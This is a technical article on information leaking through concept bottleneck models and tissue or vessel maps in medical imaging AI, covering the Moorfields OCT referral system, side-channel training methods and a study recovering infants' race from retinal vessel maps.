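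They could still depend on a leak shared by both first stages. For example, a new "is 4" detector trained on similar digits might well track the general appearance of the image, as the detector in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment did. Using different training images makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If accuracy falls, the new first stage may simply be worse at recognising the concepts, so the auditor should compare its concept accuracy with the original's before attributing the fall to a code.

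EVAL-X, the test by Jethani and colleagues, reverses this one by keeping the first stage's output and replacing the second stage. None of the concept bottleneck experiments described so far swaps the first stage, but the developers of the Moorfields eye-scan system did something close to that when they adapted their system to a new scanner.

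## Is hidden information always a fault, and what does removing it cost?

Removing hidden information from a system can reduce its accuracy, by an amount that depends mainly on what the named concepts leave out. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Its only concepts are 20 broad categories of five classes each. A system that used only these concepts and always recognised the right category would still have to guess among five classes, so it would be right only 20% of the time. The strict bottleneck reached 11% accuracy, and adding a side channel raised this to 60%.

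### Passing on only yes or no

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a method meant to reduce the drawbacks of yes-or-no concepts. The system uses the probabilities to draw 200 lists of yes-or-no values, rather than rounding each probability once, then gives each list to the second stage and averages the answers. If the probability of a spur is 0.55, about 110 of the lists contain "yes" for that concept. The probability therefore still affects the answer, but independent training keeps the second stage from learning to extract hidden information from the decimals.

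Missing concepts are one reason such systems lose accuracy. Another is that they draw each concept separately. Suppose an animal must have either fur or scales, and the system gives each a probability of 0.5. Separate draws will give the animal both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. The team addressed this with *autoregressive* prediction, in which the system draws one concept at a time and takes the earlier draws into account. Once it has drawn "fur", it can make "scales" very unlikely.

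On the bird photographs, with all 112 concepts, the autoregressive system identified 81.7% of birds. The system that draws each concept separately identified 79.5%, and the best jointly trained system with soft values identified 82.7%. The autoregressive system got every concept right on 81.4% of photographs, compared with 47.9% for that soft-value system. Another soft-value system, trained with less weight on concept errors, identified 82.1% of birds but got every concept right on only 0.1% of photographs.

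Leakage doesn't explain all of the difference in concept accuracy. An independently trained soft system, whose first stage never learned from the species labels, got every concept right on 48.1% of photographs, compared with 68.0% for the hard system with separate draws. The team trained the hard system for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60, which may account for much of that gap.

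The method also worked on hospital records, where the task was to predict an early-warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The autoregressive system was right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best soft system at 48.0%, although each pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of about 25. In both tasks, the concepts contained everything the answer depended on. With complete lists like these, Havasi and colleagues could block leakage through the decimals while losing about one percentage point of accuracy or less.

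### Penalising extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training never creates a real bottleneck, because it optimises each value to identify its concept but doesn't penalise other information in that value. Their *minimal concept bottleneck model* adds that penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the value's target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target.

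If two knees without bone spurs get the values −2 and −4, the penalty disappears only when both values move to −3 and no longer distinguish the knees. The system also adds random noise to every value, which obscures any small differences that remain.

To measure leakage, the team left some properties of the images off the concept list. They then tested how much the machine's concept values reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table gives this reduction as a percentage, along with the accuracy of the answers.

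| Images | Measure | Ordinary bottleneck | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Hidden information | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| | Accuracy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 32.2 | 30.1 |
| Birds | Hidden information | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| | Accuracy | 77.6 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| Everyday photographs | Hidden information | 18.5 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
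| | Accuracy | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 70.5 |

In the first task, the system had to name an object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size, which reveal almost nothing about shape. A strict bottleneck should do badly on this task, and it did with the strong penalty. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a loss of accuracy should not count against their method, because that accuracy came from information outside the concepts.

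With the weak penalty on the coloured shapes, the hidden-information score fell to 2.5%, yet the system still named every shape. The score covered only the colours of the wall and floor, but the system needed the shape itself. A low leakage score can therefore falsely reassure auditors if it doesn't cover the information that matters.

The penalty removed much less on photographs, where even the strong version left most of the measured leakage in place and lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult with varied images. Developers also have to choose the penalty's strength without labels for the hidden properties, so the team suggests indirect measures, such as how closely the similarities between images computed from the machine's values match those computed from the true concepts.

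### Moving extra information into a side channel

Designers can also give the second stage the extra information without putting it in the named values. Havasi and colleagues did this by adding unnamed yes-or-no values, 100 of them for the birds. That is more than enough to distinguish the 200 species, since eight such values can form 256 patterns.

Their side channel has an off switch. When it is off, a small network guesses the unnamed values from the named concepts, so the answer depends on the image only through those concepts. The team trained systems on incomplete concept lists to test this. With the channel on, the system was about as accurate as a leaky soft system, and with it off, about as accurate as a strict one. They also used the two modes to estimate how complete a concept list is:

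$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

The score is the information that the concepts $c$ carry about the answer $y$, divided by the information that the concepts and the image $x$ together carry about $y$. A score of 1 means that the image adds no information about the answer beyond what the concepts carry.

Havasi and colleagues found that corrections remained effective with side channels, except for some loss on birds when the system had only one or two groups of named concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, though, cites their work for the view that side channels make corrections less useful.

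Zabounidis and colleagues tested how much a system uses its concepts in normal operation by giving the second stage the concepts of a different, randomly chosen image. They also tested it with random unnamed values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on birds and knee X-rays for systems with all the usual concepts.

| Images | System | Own concepts | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random unnamed values |
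|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | No side channel | 75 | 99 | 2 | n/a |
| | Plain side channel | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| | Side channel with penalty | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| Knees | No side channel | 69 | 96 | 39 | n/a |
| | Plain side channel | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| | Side channel with penalty | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

With a plain side channel, the bird classifier was almost as accurate when given the wrong bird's concepts as when using the concepts it had predicted. Correcting the concepts to their true values still raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%. The true concepts probably helped it choose between similar species, whereas the wrong bird's concepts would usually support a species that was already an unlikely answer. An auditor who tried only true corrections would have concluded that the concepts mattered a great deal.

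The penalty in the table discourages overlap between the named and unnamed values. A helper network learns to predict the unnamed values from the concepts, and training penalises the system if those predictions fit an image's own unnamed values better than another image's. This made both systems depend much more on their concepts, but it lowered accuracy by three points on birds and five on knees, leaving the knee system slightly worse than one with no side channel. On the task with 20 broad categories, the penalty did not lower accuracy, which stayed at 60%, while accuracy when given another image's category fell from 59% to 8%.

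### The case for leaving some information in

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept lists are usually incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. As a result, strict bottlenecks usually lose accuracy.

An experiment by Marcou and colleagues supports this. They reduced the concept list for a set of animal photographs from 85 concepts to nine. A weighted sum of the nine true values identified 76.2% of the animals, so even perfect concept detection would leave many errors. A strict bottleneck identified 68.2%. Their system with a side channel identified 91.8%, close to the 92.5% of an ordinary network.

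Leakage is *benign*, in Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, if it meets two conditions. Let $C$ be the true concepts, $\hat{C}_i$ the machine's entry for concept $i$, and $R$ the unnamed values, which a correction leaves alone. For a system with a side channel, the conditions are:

$$\text{Sufficiency:} \quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:} \quad I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid R, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

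The subscript $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$. Sufficiency means that the unnamed values hold all the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the true concepts. Localisation means that the entry for "bone spurs" adds as much information about the grade as the true finding would. If the unnamed values also recorded the spurs, the entry would add little, and correcting it might have little effect.

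To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds an error term to the training total. For each training image, the program replaces all the machine's concepts with the true ones, leaves the unnamed values unchanged, and measures the error in the resulting answer. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this error achieves sufficiency if corrections change only the concept entries and the second stage is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localisation, but the paper suggests that it tends to follow because networks favour simple solutions, and using the supplied concepts is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

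The extra term matters most when the side channel is large. Marcou and colleagues trained bird classifiers with 500 unnamed values. Correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged without the term, but with it, corrections worked about as well as they did with only 20 unnamed values.

Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is the 22-concept bird classifier from the previous section, which used a side channel of 500 unnamed values to beat a strict bottleneck by 73.3% to 47.6%. The two systems recognised the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Each system's second stage was a weighted sum, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two systems shared 4.31 of the five, while two strict systems trained from different random settings shared 4.45. Without the extra training term, the side-channel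 system's overlap with the strict one fell to 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga questions why people would call the strict system interpretable but not the other.

The same training term even made corrections improve an ordinary network's answers. During training, the program overwrote 22 of the network's internal values with true concepts, but nothing rewarded the network for predicting the concepts itself. The 22 values still predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. Espinosa Zarlenga sees these results as a sign that the term encourages localisation. They also give auditors reason for caution, because the values predicted the concepts much less reliably than those in the trained bottlenecks did, and the rest of the network could bypass them.

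### Does the list still explain the decision?

A strict bottleneck doesn't have to lose as much accuracy as it did in the bird experiment. With the same number of concepts, 22, Marcou and colleagues' strict bottleneck identified 47.9% of birds, while a weighted sum of the concepts' true values identified 84.9%. Most of the strict system's errors therefore came from values that didn't match the labels, not from missing concepts. Some mismatches were unavoidable, because the labels are shared across a species and describe features that a photograph may not show. With all 112 concepts, the strict bottleneck reached 69.6%, slightly above an ordinary network's 68.6%. Developers who can collect more labels may not need the side channel.

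The comparison of weights also leaves out most of the inputs. The bird classifier computes a score for each species:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{22} w_i \hat{c}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{500} v_j r_j + \text{constant}$$

A list of the five largest weights doesn't show how much the unnamed values contribute to the score. Suppose those five weights all belong to named concepts and equal 1, while each of 500 unnamed values has a weight of 0.1. If all five concepts are present, they add 5 to the score. If each unnamed value is 1 or −1 and their signs all favour the same species, together they add 50. If the signs are random, their total is still typically about $0.1 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 2.2$ in either direction. The unnamed values also have no fixed scale, so a small weight can multiply a large number.

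Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, separate two questions that this comparison combines: whether a person can follow the rule and whether they can understand its inputs. They imagine a system with one unnamed value that already encodes the answer. If the rule is a weighted sum, a reader can easily see that the decision comes from that value but can't tell what the value is based on.

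Debot and Marra's *Sidechannel Independence Score* directly measures how much a system's decisions depend on its side channel. The tester runs the system normally, then again with unnamed values that don't depend on the image, for example by averaging over the values from the training images. The score is the share of decisions that stay the same. They found that existing designs depended heavily on their side channels when trained only for accuracy. Penalizing disagreement between the two runs during training substantially reduced this dependence.

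They also point out that even with a complete concept list, a model may need the side channel if its second stage is too simple to express the whole rule. The side channel then has to supply the missing part, so making the second stage easier to read can make decisions depend more on unreadable values.

Experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the extra training term makes decisions depend on the concepts. They trained their second stage on true concepts and the unnamed values, which amounts to using that term alone. Their bird classifier also used a single layer of weights. Yet with a plain side channel, its accuracy hardly fell when it was given another bird's concepts. Their list of concepts was complete and Espinosa Zarlenga's was not, so the two systems may behave differently, but the term doesn't guarantee that a system relies on its concepts.

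Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such worries that partial explanations are still useful, and that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The second point confuses why a bird belongs to a species with why the system named that species. Twenty-two concepts may not be enough to identify the species, but if nothing leaks, they are all that a strict second stage used. With a side channel, the decision also depends on information that isn't on the list.

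A partial explanation may well be enough for someone who wants an accurate second opinion and a way to give the system hints. It isn't enough for an audit, because every finding on the list could be correct while the side channel passed on, say, the corner marker of a hospital that treats mostly severe cases. If the side channel can be switched off, an overseer could run every case with and without it and send a person the cases where the answers differ. When the answers agree, the named concepts are enough to produce the decision, although the normal run may not have relied on them.

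### When a true correction makes the answer worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation, don't ensure that corrections remain useful, although benign leakage was supposed to allow this. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, replacing a wrong concept with the true one can do arbitrarily large harm.

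Their proof uses a case small enough to follow by hand. A named concept $C$ and an unlisted factor $U$ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is $C + 10U$. The machine misreads $C$ in 1% of cases. It also passes on one unnamed value $Z$, which is 0 if its reading of the concept equals $U$ and 1 if the two differ. The second stage compares the concept entry with $Z$ to work out $U$, then computes the answer. Here is a case with $C = 1$ and $U = 0$ in which the machine misreads the concept as 0:

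| | Concept entry | $Z$ | $U$ as worked out | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The machine computed $Z$ from its mistaken reading, and correcting the concept doesn't update $Z$. The second stage therefore gets $U$ wrong, and an error of 1 becomes an error of 10. Over all cases, the correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The damage has no upper limit, because the 10 can be replaced with any larger number.

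The two conditions don't rule this out because they only compare amounts of information. Someone who knows $C$ still has one bit of uncertainty about the answer, and $Z$ removes 0.92 bits of it, so sufficiency nearly holds. Given $Z$, the concept entry adds one bit about the answer, as much as the true concept does, so localisation holds too. But the second stage also uses the concept entry as the key for decoding $Z$, and neither condition covers that use.

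Espinosa Zarlenga had already cautioned that no property of the intermediate values can guarantee useful corrections, because the corrections also depend on the second stage. The theorem also does not refute the proposed training method. Training on true concepts would have exposed the large errors in this example and should have pushed the system to store $U$ directly. However, that training only covers cases where someone has corrected every concept, and an overseer with dozens of concepts to check will usually correct only a few.

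Verghese and colleagues measured how error changes as concepts are corrected. They created 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained systems with a side channel on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without the extra training term, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average error measure by 0.0198. With the term, it reduced the measure by 0.0019. Even so, in 91.2% of the correction sequences, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

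One likely reason is that partial corrections create combinations the second stage has never seen, such as a corrected wing colour next to a misread colour for the rest of the bird and unnamed values that fit the original mistake. The team's remedy is a *monotonic* training term, which penalises the system if one more correction increases the error:

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\ \text{error after the correction} - \text{error before it})$$

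During training, the program picks a random set of concepts to correct, then one more, and computes this penalty. Together with the earlier term, the penalty reduced the share of harmful sequences from 91.2% to 51.4% and the average worst increase in error during a sequence from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%, but the concept predictions were slightly less accurate than in systems trained with neither term.

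The percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase in average error, however small. Experts would also choose which concepts to correct instead of working in random order. But an average can hide harm to individual cases, since corrections that help most birds may still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of what identifies a species, and those omissions are what lead designers to add a side channel.

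Neither training term limits how much a decision depends on the unnamed values in the side channel. The monotonic term adjusts those values, along with the second stage, so that corrections do less harm. An overseer can then correct the system more safely but still can't read what those values contribute.

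## What does the Moorfields eye-scan system show?

DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built the best-known two-stage system in medicine to decide how urgently a patient needs to see a retina specialist. It has no side channel and passes on only plain categories, so it avoids several of the faults described so far. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) presented its readable step partly as an answer to the worry that doctors can't see inside a neural network.

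### From scan to referral

The input is an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which works like ultrasound but uses near-infrared light. The scan is a three-dimensional image of the macula, the central part of the retina, in 128 parallel slices. The first stage turns the scan into a segmentation map by giving every point one of 15 labels. Twelve labels mark features of the eye, such as the retina, fluid inside or beneath it, and three kinds of detachment of the pigment layer under it. The other three mark faults in the image, such as the gap left when a patient blinks.

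Ophthalmologists labelled 877 training scans by hand, but only about three slices in each. This took about as much work as labelling 21 scans completely, and it let the team include many more patients and diseases.

The team then ran the finished first stage on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients and trained the second stage on the resulting maps, together with each patient's diagnoses and correct referral. This is the sequential training described earlier. The second stage outputs probabilities for four referral decisions (urgent, semi-urgent, routine, and observation only) and for ten diagnostic labels, including "normal". A referral is urgent if new blood vessels are growing from the layer beneath the retina, because this can destroy sight quickly.

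Even an expert can't tell which tissue some parts of a scan show. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of the first stage, each from different random settings. Their maps tend to agree except where the image is ambiguous. Five copies of the second stage each process all five maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

A clinician sees the suggested referral, the probability of each diagnosis and the volume of each tissue. The viewer also has front-on thickness maps for ten of the tissues, and it can show any slice of the scan next to its labelled version. The clinician can switch between the five segmentation maps. According to the patent *Generalizable Medical Image Analysis Using Segmentation and Classification Neural Networks* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2020), this can show that a diagnosis becomes more or less likely depending on how the system interprets a particular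 structure. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one structure, because two maps of the same eye may differ in several places.

### Accuracy with and without the map

The main test used scans from 997 new patients. The team determined the right referral for each patient from their full records, including what doctors learned after the scan. The system got 5.5% of referrals wrong. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans, and the two best, both specialists, got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong. The system's advantage over those two was not statistically significant, but it did significantly better than the other six. It never recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

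The experts improved when they could also see a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, which the system did not receive. Five of them then did about as well as the system.

De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single-stage network that went straight from the raw scan to the referral. It had nearly the same design as the second stage and was trained on the same 14,884 cases. Its error rate was 5.5%, the same as the two-stage system's, so the readable step did not measurably reduce accuracy. A small reduction could have gone undetected, because no error rate between 3.9% and 7.3% would have differed significantly from the two-stage system's.

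Equal accuracy doesn't show that the map contains the whole medical basis for the decision. The 15 labels may cover everything that matters for referral, or hidden information may make up for what they leave out, as it did in Mahinpei and colleagues' bottleneck, which lacked the third concept.

A good reason to favour the innocent explanation is that the team chose the labels to distinguish all the diagnoses relevant to referral, which leaves less for hidden information to add. De Fauw and colleagues warn that the design may not transfer directly to tasks where a tissue map leaves out something the diagnosis needs. For such cases they suggest allowing several labels per point, or adding channels for continuous features such as inflammation, though continuous values would again let information through in their decimals.

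### A new first stage for a new scanner

The team ran the most informative experiment for an auditor because all the training scans came from one model of scanner, made by Topcon, and hospitals use others. Scans from Heidelberg Engineering's Spectralis have higher contrast and show the layer beneath the retina more clearly. The team tested the system on Spectralis scans, then retrained only the first stage and tested it again. They also ran a smaller trial with Zeiss's Cirrus scanner.

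| Scanner | Hand-labelled scans used to train the first stage | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 877 Topcon | 5.5% (55 of 997) |
| Spectralis | 877 Topcon | 46.6% (54 of 116) |
| Spectralis | 877 Topcon and 152 Spectralis | 3.4% (4 of 116) |
| Cirrus | 877 Topcon | 16.4% |
| Cirrus | Retrained with 6 Cirrus scans | 9.8% |

The original first stage wrongly marked the clearer structures in Spectralis scans as extra layers of the retina. Its five copies also produced very different maps of the same eye. Someone looking at the maps could have seen that the system had failed, but could not have seen this from a single-stage network's referral alone.

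Retraining the first stage brought the error rate down to 3.4%, although the second stage had never been trained on a map from a Spectralis scan. This is close to the test described earlier, in which an auditor connects a new first stage to an old second stage.

The second stage made no more mistakes with the Spectralis than with the Topcon scanner. This suggests that it was using the arrangement of the tissues, which the two sets of maps have in common, rather than a trace of the Topcon. For example, the Topcon's noise might have left slightly ragged edges on the labelled retina, and the edges might have been more ragged in patients with severe disease. A second stage that depended on those edges should have made more mistakes with the Spectralis, because its noise is different and the retrained first stage would respond to it differently.

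Image networks can depend on such traces. Jeffry Hogg, a researcher at Moorfields and the University of Birmingham, told The Ophthalmologist that a model trained on images from one type of device may do worse on images from another because it picks up subtle differences between them.

The evidence is only partial. With four errors in 116 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%, so the test could have missed the loss of a hidden signal worth two or three percentage points. The new first stage was also not entirely independent of the old one. It had a separate input branch for each type of scanner, but most of the network had the same design, and its training data included all 877 original scans. The two stages could therefore share tendencies, including errors.

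A signal that both scanners record would also survive the change. For example, a cloudy lens, which is more common in older patients, weakens the light that reaches the retina on any scanner. If this makes the labels at tissue edges less regular, the second stage could learn something about the patient's age from the irregularity, and age is associated with eye disease. The test patients also all came from Moorfields, so the experiment couldn't show whether the system depends on how that hospital selects or scans its patients.

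### Room for hidden information

Two features of the design should limit leakage. The second stage receives one category at each point, not the 15 probabilities the first stage computes, so the exact probabilities can't pass on extra information. The original first stage also learned only from hand-labelled tissue, so its training did not reward it for passing on clues about the referral.

It is slightly less clear whether referral decisions influenced the retrained first stage. The team chose that stage's settings partly by its performance on 112 Spectralis scans, which the paper describes in one place as hand-segmented and in another as labelled with referral decisions. Even if they did, choosing a few settings this way gives a network far less opportunity to develop a code than joint training does.

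On the other hand, the map is enormous compared with a list of ten findings. Before the second stage receives it, the system reduces it to 300 points in depth, 350 across and 43 slices. With 15 possible labels at each point, the map could carry up to

$$300 \times 350 \times 43 \times \log_2 15 \approx 4{,}515{,}000 \times 3.907 \approx 17.6 \text{ million bits}$$

A choice among four referrals needs at most two bits. Even with ten yes-or-no diagnoses, the output needs no more than 12.

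The 17.6 million bits are an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that all 15 labels are equally common and that every point varies independently. In the hand-labelled training slices, the layers beneath the retina made up 51% of the points, while several signs of disease made up less than 0.2% each. With these proportions, the average uncertainty about a label falls from 3.9 bits to about 2.1, and the bound falls to about 9.4 million bits.

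Neighbouring points also tend to have the same label. A healthy eye is mostly four layers, so a map of it consists largely of the three boundaries between them. The map has $350 \times 43 = 15{,}050$ columns, and stating the depth of three boundaries in each column takes at most $3 \times \log_2 300 \approx 24.7$ bits, or about 370,000 bits for the whole map. The real number is lower because the boundaries are fairly smooth, so the depth in one column largely predicts the depth in the next.

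Most of that information is also legitimate, because the map is supposed to convey the thickness of the retina and the position of fluid. Calculating the map's capacity can't show how much of the rest, if any, is leakage.

The calculation does show that there is enough room for leakage. Moving one boundary up or down by a single point changes its depth by 7.8 micrometres, which a person would hardly notice. If the first stage could do this independently in each column, it could pass on 15,050 extra bits. Unlike CycleGAN's training, the Moorfields training did not reward hidden detail of this kind, so any leak would have to be a by-product of learning to label tissue, like the one in the handwritten-digit experiment.

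Such by-products are possible because the first stage processes nine neighbouring slices at a time, and the label for a point can depend on anything in them. In a Topcon scan, nine slices make a slab about 0.4 millimetres thick that extends across the full width and depth of the image. The label can therefore depend on most of what an ophthalmologist would look at on a single slice, but not on distant slices.

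This is most likely to matter in the ambiguous parts of the scan. Suppose a small bump under the retina could be either a harmless-looking deposit or a detachment containing new blood vessels, and the image of the bump alone doesn't show which. The first stage has to assign one label. If there is fluid elsewhere in the slab, it might label the bump a detachment, because detachments and fluid often occur together. The label would then partly reflect the fluid. A doctor might reason the same way, with good results, but a reader who took the bump and the fluid as two separate signs of disease would be counting the same evidence twice. The reader also couldn't call the label wrong, since nobody can tell from the image which label is right.

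This example also shows that the map leaves part of the diagnosis unexplained. One of the labels is "fibrovascular pigment epithelium detachment", a detachment containing blood vessels and scar tissue, which is a major sign of the disease that makes a referral urgent. A first stage that applies this label has already done much of the diagnosis. The map shows where the system found the detachment but not what in the scan led it to that conclusion. To check the label, an expert has to compare it with the scan, and experts often disagree about difficult scans. The eight experts in the main test were unanimous on only 63.5% of patients, even with the photographs and notes.

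The three labels for image faults raise a different problem, because they are readable but don't describe the eye. If patients with poor sight tend to blink more during a scan, the second stage could learn to treat a blink as a sign of disease. The map would show the blink, but few clinicians would think of it as part of the reason for a referral.

The step after the map is completely transparent for two of the ten diagnostic labels, drusen (small deposits under the retina) and epiretinal membrane (a thin layer of tissue on the retina's surface). In the published results, De Fauw and colleagues based both labels directly on the volume of the corresponding tissue in the map, without using the second network. A reader can check the volume and compare it with a threshold. The AUCs for these labels were 97.4% and 96.6%, which are high but the lowest of the ten. The other eight ranged from 98.0%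 to 100%, but their probabilities came from a network whose rule nobody can read.

### Claims about explanation, and the missing test

The paper's claim about what the map explains is fairly cautious: the approach "offers potential insights into the decision process". The patent goes further and says the intermediate output can provide "an explanation of the final classification". Moorfields Eye Hospital's public web page *Google DeepMind* says the technology can provide information that explains to professionals "how it arrived at its decisions".

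The stronger claims need evidence that the second stage uses the labels in the same sense as a clinician. The only test of this that De Fauw and colleagues report is the change of scanner. For example, they didn't remove a patch of fluid from a map to see whether the referral changed, or smooth the boundaries to see whether it stayed the same.

Both of those tests would take little work for someone who had the system. Replacing the machine's maps with hand-drawn ones, the equivalent of giving a bottleneck the true concepts, would take much more. The second stage needs 43 labelled slices per scan, and the ophthalmologists had labelled only about three. Redrawing the maps for the 116 Spectralis patients would mean labelling 4,988 slices, nearly twice the roughly 2,600 in the original training set.

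Outsiders can't easily run even the tests that take little work. The code contains proprietary components that the team could not release, and the patients' scans are not public. The paper describes the networks in enough detail for others to build something similar, but testing a rebuilt system wouldn't establish what the original second stage had learned.

### What happened in clinical use

The system did not go into routine use in the years after publication. Pearse Keane, the Moorfields ophthalmologist who started the collaboration, told a conference in early 2024 that it was "not in real-world use" (AOP, *Professor Pearse Keane on the transformative power of AI*, 2024). He told Jones much the same a year later (*The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, 2025). The obstacles he described had little to do with hidden information. Developers have to rewrite experimental code to medical-device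 standards and collect evidence for regulators. Someone also has to pay for the product, support it and accept legal liability if a patient goes blind. Keane added that such systems are "quite brittle" and won't necessarily work on different scanners.

A trial called HERMES later tested the system on patients of high-street opticians in the UK. Under the trial's protocol (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*), researchers were to record the system's recommendations but not act on them, so the trial measured the system's accuracy, not its effect on care.

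*Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system could process scans from only 204 of the 396 participants. The system supported two manufacturers' scanners, and 30% of the images from those scanners had an unsuitable size or format. The segmentation map was meant to make the second stage independent of the scanner, but the first stage still had to read the file.

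The system recommended a referral for 96% of the people who needed one, as judged by the independent experts who set the trial's reference standard. It correctly recommended no referral for only 20% of those who didn't need one (uncertainty range 8% to 37%). It identified 74% of the urgent cases and correctly classed 90% of the rest as not urgent. It performed worse than hospital specialists who reviewed the scans remotely, and about as well as the opticians' own optometrists.

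These results are not directly comparable with the 5.5% error rate from 2018. Optometrists already suspected retinal disease in every participant, so the large majority needed a referral. The human experts also considered the patient's history and preferences, while the system had only the scan.

*Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the trial's longer report, includes a later analysis that suggests where much of the disagreement came from. Every referral the system had recommended was correct when the researchers judged it by the system's own preset referral rules instead of the experts' decisions. In the 2018 scheme, "observation only" meant that a scan showed none of the listed kinds of disease, so even a mild condition called for at least a routine referral, whereas an expert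 might leave the same patient in the optometrist's care.

The rules don't account for all the errors. The system detected 68% of the diagnoses made by the experts, and 83% when the researchers applied the rule-based standard. To find the cause of the remaining errors, someone would have to compare each map with its scan and see whether the first stage mislabelled the tissue or the second stage produced the wrong diagnosis from the map. But many of the unnecessary referrals probably involved neither kind of mistake. A clinician could agree with every label on the map and with the diagnosis, and still think the patient didn't need to go to hospital.

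## Has hidden information been found in other medical systems?

The Moorfields team didn't report checking whether its tissue maps contained information about anything besides tissue. Other researchers checked a simpler kind of map, which shows only the blood vessels of the retina, and found that a network could use it to tell Black infants from White ones.

### Vessel maps of infants' eyes

The maps come from screening for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind babies born very early. Doctors look for retinal vessels that are unusually wide or twisted. Some automated systems work in two stages. The first draws a grey map of the vessels from a colour photograph, and the second makes the diagnosis from the map. The back of the eye tends to be darker in Black infants. A colour photograph shows this clearly, but a vessel map doesn't seem to show it at all, so developers expected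 the map to keep pigment from affecting the diagnosis.

Coyner, Singh and colleagues tested this expectation in *Not Color Blind* (2021), published in final form in JAMA Ophthalmology as *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias* (2023). They used 4,095 photographs of 245 infants, 94 identified by their parents as Black and 151 as White. Because disease or treatment could have revealed an infant's race, they included only infants who had never been treated and whose vessels three experts judged normal. No infant appeared in both the training and the test images.

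The first stage was a *U-Net*, a common type of network for labelling the parts of an image. For every pixel, it estimates the probability that the pixel belongs to a main artery or vein, and the map stores this as a brightness from 0 to 255. A brightness of 200, for example, stands for a probability of 78%. The team then simplified the maps in three ways:

- *Thresholding* turns every pixel below a chosen brightness black.
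- *Binarising* turns every remaining pixel fully white, so the map no longer contains different probabilities.
- *Skeletonising* thins every vessel to a line one pixel wide, so the map no longer contains widths.

For each version, the team trained a new network to predict race. The table gives each network's AUC for infants in the test set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each infant's score is the median score across all their images.

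| Brightness of the pixels kept | Grey map | Binarised | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 50 or more | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.970 |
| 100 or more | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| 150 or more | 0.965 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| 200 or more | 0.936 | 0.891 | 0.943 |
| 230 or more | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.703 |
| 250 or more | 0.654 | 0.505 | 0.526 |
| 10 or less | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| 75 to 150 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.980 |

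With the original colour photographs, the AUC was 1.000, so drawing the map removed almost none of the information about race.

Passing on only black or white pixels would not have helped much. Ordinary rounding turns a pixel white if its probability is at least 50%, which is a brightness of about 128. In the rows on either side of that value, 100 and 150, the binarised maps still gave AUCs of about 0.97. Binarising without a threshold raised the AUC slightly, probably because it made very faint pixels as bright as the vessels.

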